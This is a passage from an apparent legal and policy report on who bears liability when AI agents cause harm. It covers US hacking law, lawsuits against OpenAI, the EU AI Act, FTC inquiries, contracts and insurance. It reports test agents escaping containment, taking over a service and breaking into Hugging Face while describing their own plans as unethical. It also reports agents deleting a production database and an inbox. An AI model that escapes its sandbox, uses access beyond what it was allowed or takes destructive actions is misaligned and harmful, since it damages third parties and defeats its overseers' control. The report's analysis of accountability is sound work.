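In Van Buren v United States (2021), the US Supreme Court largely settled whether misusing valid access counts as exceeding it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he hadn't violated the Act. It read the Act to mean that people exceed authorised access when they enter files, folders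 or databases that are off limits to them, not when they enter permitted ones for a bad reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, but left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and written policies do too.

This reading excludes much of what agents do wrong. Suppose a company gives an agent a login for its whole customer database and tells it to read only the Canadian records. If the agent reads the French ones, it has broken its instructions but probably hasn't exceeded authorised access, because the login opened that part of the database. If the login covered only the Canadian records and the agent found a way round that limit, its access to the French ones was unauthorised. Whether access is authorised under the CFAA therefore depends more on the agent's technical access than on its instructions, and an agent with a token that opens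 everything, like the one at PocketOS, can do very little that exceeds its authorised access.

OpenAI's agents are an easier case on this point. They were outsiders at Hugging Face, and the tokens they used belonged to other people.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter about the defendant's state of mind. Under section 1, a person must cause a computer to perform a function, intend to secure access to a program or data, and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so a hacker who sends out a program to break into whatever it can find is guilty. A tester who believes the program is attacking a dummy target isn't guilty, because they don't know the access is unauthorised.

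### Whose permission counts

At Hugging Face, nobody with any right to the data had agreed to the agents' entry. Authorisation is harder to judge when an account holder agrees but the system's owner refuses. In two cases from 2016, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the owner. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm, which then revoked his access to its database. His associates got in with the login of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it. The court held that her consent did not authorise the access because the firm had withdrawn its own. In Facebook v Power Ventures, a company sent messages through its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. The court held it liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

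Amazon therefore had good reason to think that the same court would help it against Perplexity over the shopping assistant in the Comet browser. Amazon had refused permission before the launch and again afterwards. It could have blocked the assistant if the assistant had identified itself as an AI agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

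On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. A central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), was whether the user's consent was enough. Chesney thought it wasn't, and found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Weld's *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused her order within days while it considered the appeal.

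The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August without deciding whose permission mattered. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), concentrated on the word "accesses". The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Because the assistant is a tool and cannot be the "whoever" in the statute, the judges had to choose between Perplexity and the user as the one who "accesses", and they chose the user. They reached the same result under the CDAFA.

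Smith gave two further reasons for caution. The first was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case. The second was that if Perplexity was committing a crime by entering Amazon's store, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted to criminalise people who shop with an assistant.

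McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had earlier called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agentic AI. That seems harsh, since the appeals judges found little or no case law on the subject and distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court there had assumed there was access.

The owner's refusal still has some legal effect after this decision. Nosal and Power Ventures remain good law, and Smith noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The court left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains access, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

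The court's treatment of the user as the one who gains access is convincing when the user has asked for what the assistant does, but less so when the assistant exceeds its permissions. Suppose a user sends the assistant to buy socks and it gets into another customer's account to use a discount code. The user never intended that entry. On the court's reasoning, Perplexity may not have entered anything, and the assistant is only a tool, so the statute might not apply to anyone.

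OpenAI could not easily use this decision to avoid liability for the Hugging Face intrusion, because no customer had set the agents to work. OpenAI built them, chose their task and ran them on its own machines. If a tool can't count as the one accessing a computer, OpenAI is the only plausible candidate. Whether it did so intentionally is still an open question.

### Four ways to supply the intent

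Criminal lawyers call a guilty state of mind *mens rea* or *scienter*, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes it as what usually separates wrongful acts from innocent ones. American criminal codes often distinguish four states of mind, following the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published as a template in 1962.

| State of mind | Meaning | What it would require at OpenAI |
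|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to bring the result about | Someone wanted the agents to enter an outside company's systems |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Someone was practically certain that they would |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Someone saw a serious risk that they would and went ahead without good reason |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | Someone ought to have seen the risk |

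The evidence against OpenAI is strongest for negligence and recklessness, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires the access to be intentional, which normally means that the defendant acted knowingly or purposely.

A prosecutor could start from the fact that OpenAI intentionally launched the agents and wanted them to hack a target. However, OpenAI had set up that target itself, so intending to break into it was not a crime. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, partly because nothing suggests that the companies designed their models to break into other networks.

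The nearest precedent is United States v Morris. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed machines around the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the statute as it then stood required him to intend the access but not the damage. Morris therefore couldn't excuse himself by saying that his program had gone further than he wanted. Someone who deliberately sends an agent into a rival's network today couldn't use that excuse either if the agent deleted files there. But Morris had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use. As far as the evidence shows, OpenAI had not, so its case lacks the intent to gain unauthorised access that the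 court required.

The second way is to argue from warnings. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leave their test environment, reach the internet and take control of an internal service. After that, as the lawyer Elimu Kajunju points out in Johnson's article, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know what its agents could do. But a company can know that its agent is able to break into another company without being practically certain that it will.

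Numbers could narrow the difference. Suppose each test run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, and a developer starts 5,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The developer is then practically certain that an agent will break in somewhere, though it can't tell which agent or where. Courts have generally been unwilling to treat this kind of statistical knowledge as knowledge of the particular harm. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will die, but nobody charges it with knowingly killing him. Part of the firm's defence, however, is that skyscrapers are worth the risk and that it took proper care. A developer that kept running the same tests without fixing anything would struggle to make that argument.

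Recklessness fits OpenAI's restart of the tests much better than knowledge does. The CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Federal law has no offence of reckless hacking comparable to manslaughter. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. According to the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he thinks a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". Most criminal lawyers would call that knowledge. The public record does not show that OpenAI was that certain.

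Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Tucker quotes him as adding that he isn't sure the models are quite tigers without locks. The comparison explains well why the owner should pay for the injuries, but it doesn't make the owner guilty of an offence that requires an intention to injure.

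A third possibility is the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who uses a blameless person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though the boy had no part in her plan. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

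The doctrine of innocent agency moves only the act from the boy to the mother, who had the intention from the start. It seems to suit software agents because a program is about as innocent as an agent can be and often reaches its goal by a route nobody planned. But the doctrine cannot supply an intention when nobody wanted the intrusion. A court hardly needs it when a user tells an agent to steal a competitor's price list, because hackers have always used programs as tools.

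The last way is through the company. American federal courts have held corporations guilty of their employees' crimes since New York Central v United States (1909), as long as the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A company can be guilty even if it forbade the crime. In United States v Hilton Hotels (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent broke antitrust law by threatening to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association. His superiors had told him not to do this, but the company was still guilty. A court needs a human employee who committed the crime, however, and at OpenAI the forbidden acts were carried out by software. If software counted as an employee, Hilton would be a strong precedent against OpenAI.

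Courts have sometimes established what a company knew by combining what several employees knew. In United States v Bank of New England (1987), the jury could combine what different staff knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals and the bank's duty to report them. This might matter at OpenAI, where different staff saw the warnings of May and June. Their combined knowledge would show that OpenAI knew its agents could escape from a test and take over a server. It wouldn't show that anyone intended an attack on Hugging Face, and courts have been much more reluctant to establish a company's intent this way than its knowledge.

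All four ways work when at least one person wanted or expected the intrusion. When nobody did, they can show at most that people took a serious risk. Johnson reports that lawmakers and lawyers are also considering the Federal Trade Commission's powers and new federal laws. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone, so it could pursue a developer over its public statements about testing.

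Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, favours strict liability for developers, a civil remedy that would avoid the question of intent. He was a witness at the hearing of 30 September listed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI*. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could recover its losses regardless of what anyone at OpenAI intended, but this would not make anyone guilty of hacking.

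### LASST v OpenAI

The day before that hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST says OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The case may test how far a civil court will assign blame without proof of intent.

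According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, which makes it an offence to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone or something else to access it. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". To counter the argument that the agents acted by themselves, LASST relies on California's ban on the defence that an AI autonomously caused the harm.

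California's CDAFA suits LASST better than the federal CFAA would. It requires knowledge instead of intention, and "causes to be accessed" describes OpenAI's part more naturally than "accesses" does. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the two statutes the same way in Amazon's case, but a federal court's interpretation of California law doesn't bind California's courts.

LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". California's Penal Code defines this as knowledge "that the facts exist" which bring an act within the law, so OpenAI needn't have known that the act was illegal, but it must have known that its agents were entering someone else's computers. The ban on blaming the AI doesn't help LASST prove this, because it only removes a defence. The ban also applies when an AI has allegedly harmed *the plaintiff*, and the computers belonged to Hugging Face rather than LASST.

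LASST tries to meet the requirement by showing that OpenAI had plenty of warning. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were "running amok". Bot Mutiny reports LASST's allegation that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took over the package service on 26 June. The June date is less damaging than it looks because OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover only on 5 July, but that was still two days before they restarted the tests.

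LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under the CDAFA, so LASST brought its case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law if the practice cost the plaintiff money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In California Medical Association v Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. But the doctors' association was protecting its own members, and it's less clear that a break-in at Hugging Face forced LASST to divert its staff.

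Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. It would have the same weakness as the claim, because an order limited to knowing access might not have covered the July attack if OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. It could still be useful, because it would give OpenAI a strong reason to check what its agents do and would make a second intrusion much harder to describe as a surprise.

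California brought its own case on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, and is seeking an injunction, disgorgement of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab faces.

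The state has alleged a kind of knowledge that is easier to prove. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI knew that it was testing the models and which safeguards it had switched off. It could dispute that it knew the safeguards were inadequate, but the state doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. In a 2017 nuisance case about lead paint, a California court similarly required proof that the manufacturers had known the paint was hazardous, but not that they had known which children it would poison.

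According to Stanciuc, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and the state also lists earlier cases involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The total matters less than when OpenAI learned of each escape, because one it discovered in September while searching its records is not evidence of what it knew when it restarted the tests in July, as one it knew about in June would be.

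### Agents' reasoning as evidence of a company's knowledge

According to Bot Mutiny, LASST also relies on METR's report to argue that some agents recognised what they were doing as "out of scope and unethical", and it quotes one that described a plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written this, it would count against OpenAI, because agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know about matters within their jobs, even if they never tell their managers. This rule stops a company from benefiting when its staff withhold bad news.

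The rule covers human agents, and the usual American view is that a program can't be an agent in law. A court could extend the rule to software, but the results would be odd. A company would be treated as knowing whatever its software agents had written a moment earlier, even across thousands of transcripts nobody could have read in time. Its guilt would depend on whether an agent had written "this is unauthorised" before breaking in. Developers would then have a reason to prefer models that don't record when an action is unauthorised, which would make later incidents harder to investigate.

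Without such a rule, the agents' reasoning proves what OpenAI knew only if someone there read it in time, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring that reasoning in these tests. Stanciuc reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face only days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own responders made the connection. In both accounts the attack was already over, so reasoning written during it can't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

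Transcripts from May and June could be much more useful to LASST. If the staff who investigated the June alert read transcripts in which agents described their own conduct as out of scope, then OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that its agents would recognise a limit and cross it anyway. That would be good evidence of recklessness, though not of an intention to attack Hugging Face. A court would want to know which transcripts staff opened, and when.

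A claimant might argue that OpenAI chose not to look. American courts treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, but the Supreme Court set a demanding test in Global-Tech v SEB (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Leaving a monitor off doesn't meet that test if nobody thought it necessary, but probably does if someone feared what it would find. Proving that fear would take an internal message or a witness.

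Anthropic's records raise the same question about timing. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that one of its targets was real while Anthropic's staff still believed the test was offline. An honest mistake of that kind rules out intent on the staff's part, whatever the model had worked out. Anthropic won't be able to rely on quite the same defence again.

A law that requires actual knowledge gives companies an incentive not to monitor their agents. If OpenAI had been monitoring the agents' reasoning in July and its staff had ignored an alert, LASST could argue that OpenAI knowingly let the attack go ahead. Because the monitoring wasn't running, OpenAI can truthfully say that nobody knew. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would remove much of this advantage because it would also cover developers who *should* have known that their agents could hack.

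## Responsibility assigned in advance by regulation, contract and insurance

Lawsuits over negligence or hacking establish fault after the harm, and often depend on what somebody knew or should have known. Legislators, companies and insurers can avoid much of the arguing over this by assigning tasks and costs beforehand. If a rule requires a company to keep its agent's logs for six months, an investigator only has to check whether the company did so. But whoever writes the rule has to guess what will go wrong.

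### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use a system in their work. The Act sets out this division in most detail for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure.

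| Task | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise and stop it | Assign competent people to do so |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Tell the provider, then the authorities |

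The provider is responsible for building in a way to stop the agent, and the deployer is responsible for having someone watch it. If an agent ignored a limit and nobody stopped it, an investigator could ask whether each had done so. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

These duties would have made little difference at PocketOS, even if the company had been European. A coding agent isn't normally high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Railway was neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent.

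Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already have separate duties, which the certification firm Nemko lists in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

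### Whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test

The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Huxiu's analysis *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes this as a structural gap that arose because legislators had finished products in mind. A prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

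Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports that the lawyer Barry Scannell thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer has put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market".

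The official's test is hard to find in the Act, where the criterion is whether a company *supplied* the model. A company can affect a market without supplying anything to it. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, but a laboratory does not put a virus on sale by letting it escape.

The Commission has better arguments that the exclusion doesn't apply. It doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents were operating in the real world when they reached Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside the laboratory. The exclusion also covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so a developer can't easily rely on it if the model escaped from a test after that.

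Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies only use internally. The Act's preamble partly supports this, because it exempts purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. OpenAI could answer that it was testing the prototype and hadn't yet put it to use. On the wording alone, Scannell seems to be right about the prototype, but his argument is much weaker for any model already on sale.

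The answer also affects whether regulators are told about an escape. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, which it did, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law names development as a trigger for regulation, but the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California begin at deployment.

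### The European and American inquiries

The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

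*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient. Among other things, the AI Office has asked developers whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

Article 91 of the Act gives the AI Office the power to demand information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it broke no other rule. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedures for evaluations and fines. The Future of Life Institute has published the text online.

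The duties began in 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out. The agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, so either company could object to being fined for something it did before the Commission had the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on what the companies have done since August.

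The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a much older and broader power, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC sent the subpoenas, formally called civil investigative demands, on 14 October. In each one, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

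On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the inquiry also includes METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents. METR sells no AI models, so the FTC may want it mainly as a witness.

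Under the definition quoted in *Civil Government Enforcement*, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone has lost money, whereas a claimant in negligence has to wait for damage. The reference to consumers is less helpful, since most of the known victims are organisations. A deception case might be easier, because the FTC could compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's own incident records.

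The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It tends to settle for an order that sets specific duties, often for 20 years, and each later breach of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. A settlement could therefore require OpenAI or Anthropic to monitor test agents, which no American statute clearly requires now. In the next inquiry, the FTC would only have to show that the company had broken the order.

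### What agent providers' terms cover

Companies also divide responsibility between themselves by contract. The most important clauses are liability caps, which limit what one party can claim from the other, and indemnities, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, often including the cost of defending a lawsuit.

Anthropic's consumer terms make users "responsible for all activity under the account". An older version of the Claude.ai terms, archived on the site ConductAtlas, goes further and requires users to indemnify Anthropic for losses related to their use of the services or "the Actions", which appears to mean whatever Claude does on the user's behalf. The quoted indemnity clause makes no exception for actions the user had forbidden.

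Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which took effect in June 2025, commit the company to defending business customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude infringes intellectual property. Customers have to cover claims connected with their own data or their breaches of Anthropic's policies. The terms also disclaim responsibility for third-party features, which might include an outside tool that an agent uses to do damage. They limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude liability for lost profits and lost data.

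Under OpenAI's 2025 business terms, OpenAI covered intellectual property claims, and the customer covered claims about applications it built with OpenAI's models, which would include many agents. For individuals, OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. Microsoft's general agreement for consumer services allowed customers to recover one month's fee, or $10 if the service was free. A Google clause quoted by ConductAtlas requires business users to "defend and indemnify" the company.

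Providers' indemnities were mostly written to cover copyright lawsuits, which companies feared when they began buying generative AI. These indemnities don't apply when an agent deletes a database, so the customer can recover no more than the contract's liability cap.

The businesses that agents deal with have terms too. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, has a clause on other people's use of a customer's account that lists "AI Agents you enable" alongside the customer's spouse and dependents. Both the agent's maker and the shop could therefore expect the agent's user to answer for the same purchase.

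### One loss under four contracts

Suppose a delivery company pays a vendor $12,000 a year for an agent. While rearranging the company's schedule, the agent finds a login for a neighbouring warehouse and switches off its refrigeration, spoiling $400,000 of food. A court finds both companies careless, puts 60% of the fault on the delivery company and 40% on the vendor, and makes each liable to the warehouse for the full amount.

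The warehouse can collect $400,000 from the delivery company, which would normally recover $160,000 of that from the vendor. But if the delivery company's contract with the vendor caps everything the vendor owes under or in connection with it at a year's fees, the delivery company recovers only $12,000.

The warehouse could sue the vendor instead. The cap wouldn't help the vendor then, because the warehouse never agreed to it. An indemnity could help, but only after the vendor had paid the warehouse. The vendor could then recover the whole sum from the delivery company, if the company still had the money.

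| Contract between the two companies | Delivery company bears | Vendor bears | Warehouse bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on liability | $240,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| Caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees | $388,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Makes the delivery company indemnify the vendor | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Same indemnity, but the delivery company has only $50,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 | $0 |

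The warehouse recovers everything in each case, because two companies can't sign away a third party's claim. It would lose only if neither company could pay or if the law gave it no claim. So even a vendor with favourable contract terms has reason to care whether its customers are solvent or insured.

Courts don't always enforce these clauses, even between the parties. English law, for example, requires many standard-form limits on liability to be reasonable, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. The delivery company would probably get little help from either rule, because it is a business that agreed to the price and the cap together.

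### Silent cover, exclusions and new policies

The delivery company might expect its insurer to pay. General liability policies cover accidental damage to other people's property, and older ones don't mention AI. Insurers call this *silent* cover, because the policy neither expressly covers the risk nor excludes it.

Silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk explicitly, has been expensive for insurers before. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya disabled computers around the world, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to state in every policy whether the policy covered cyber losses.

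Insurers began to do the same for AI in 2025. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for its management and professional liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 it emerged that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, released optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. If the delivery company's insurer had added one, the policy would probably not pay for the food.

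An exclusion matters less when an agent destroys data, because standard American general liability policies don't treat data as tangible property. The victim or deployer would turn to other kinds of insurance. Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, assigns some hypothetical losses to existing policies. An agent that leaks its login details causes a cyber loss. One that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes a professional liability (errors and omissions) loss.

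Cyber insurance coverage can also depend on what "permission" means. Many policies pay for losses from unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers, which is what Hugging Face suffered. PocketOS's own tool used the company's valid token, so an insurer could argue that the access was authorised even though the deletion wasn't. A policy that also covers system failures or operating mistakes would be more useful to a company in that position.

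Some insurers now sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla and Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer, launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started in July 2025, insures AI agents and audits them against its own safety standard.

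Insurance against declining performance may not suit an agent that exceeds its permissions. At PocketOS, for example, an insurer could say that the agent had performed as expected from Anthropic's published tests.

Li thinks the main difficulty is pricing. Agents don't behave the same way every time, and they leave sparse records. Li's example is OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. An insurer that can't tell careful deployers from careless ones has to charge them similar premiums, and the careful ones may decide not to buy insurance.

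Insurers also face a problem when many customers use the same model, because one fault could cause losses for all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its premiums to cover them. If a single shared fault would cause all the losses, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer would have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other, which could bankrupt it.

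Insurance also does not change the contract. An insurer that pays the delivery company's claim can pursue the vendor in the company's name, but it has no better rights than the company had, so it could recover at most $12,000.

### Whether the cost falls on the right party

These arrangements can push the cost onto whoever is least able to refuse it. A small company accepts its vendor's terms as written and buys a standard insurance policy with its exclusions, while a large one can negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, arrange special cover or absorb the loss. The European Parliament proposed a rule for the AI Act against unfair terms that larger firms impose on small ones, but the final Act doesn't include it.

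The usual argument is that the deployer should pay because it controls the deployment, including which logins the agent can use. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, takes a similar view of Australian law, advising organisations that the "safest approach" is to assume they will be liable for what their agents do. Deployers also know what they stand to lose, whereas a vendor that charges every customer $1,000 a month can't tell whether an agent is handling a lunch rota or a hospital's records. Without a cap on the vendor's liability, the customer with the rota would have to pay towards the hospital's risk.

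That is a good argument for some kind of cap, and for making the deployer pay when it leaves a powerful login unsecured. But the deployer doesn't control how the model was trained or whether the product stops for approval, and a typical cap is the same whichever of these caused the loss. If Cursor's guardrails failed as Crane described, PocketOS had no control over the failure, yet such a cap would have limited its claim just as much as if it had switched the guardrails off itself. Terms that matched liability to control would set a higher limit for failures of the vendor's advertised safeguards. Some large customers negotiate higher limits for particular risks, such as data breaches, so vendors can evidently write such terms.

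The control argument also counts against developers who run the agents themselves, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests. OpenAI had no customer to share the cost with, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to any terms about the tests.

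## How ordinary people divide blame between humans and machines

Contracts and statutes can settle who pays, but people still form their own views about who is to blame. Jurors bring these views to trial, and the same views can lead customers to leave a company or voters to ask for new laws. Psychologists study such views mostly with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating how much each party is to blame, often from 0 to 100. Researchers give different groups slightly different stories to learn which details change the ratings.

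### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people come to blame someone. They first notice that an event has violated a norm, then ask whether an agent, which in this paper means a person or a group and not a program, caused it. If no agent did, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the act was intentional. For an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons, and a good reason reduces the blame. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have.

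Malle and colleagues separate blame from the judgement that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without saying why, but they need to give grounds for blaming someone, such as what that person knew or could have prevented.

The first steps are easy to apply to software. At PocketOS, the loss of the database violated a norm, and the software's command caused it. Someone who thinks of the software as a tool will then look for people to blame. Since nobody intended the loss, they will consider what people should and could have prevented, such as the stray token or Railway's missing confirmation step. Someone who thinks of the software as an agent can ask what *it* intended. By its own account, it meant to delete a volume but not the production data, so the answer depends on whether the observer is asking about the deletion of the volume or the loss of the data.

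Many people blame machines, even though a strict reading of the model implies that they will blame only persons and groups. Stuart and Kneer review several experiments by Malle and other colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm.

### An AI that chooses an illegal method

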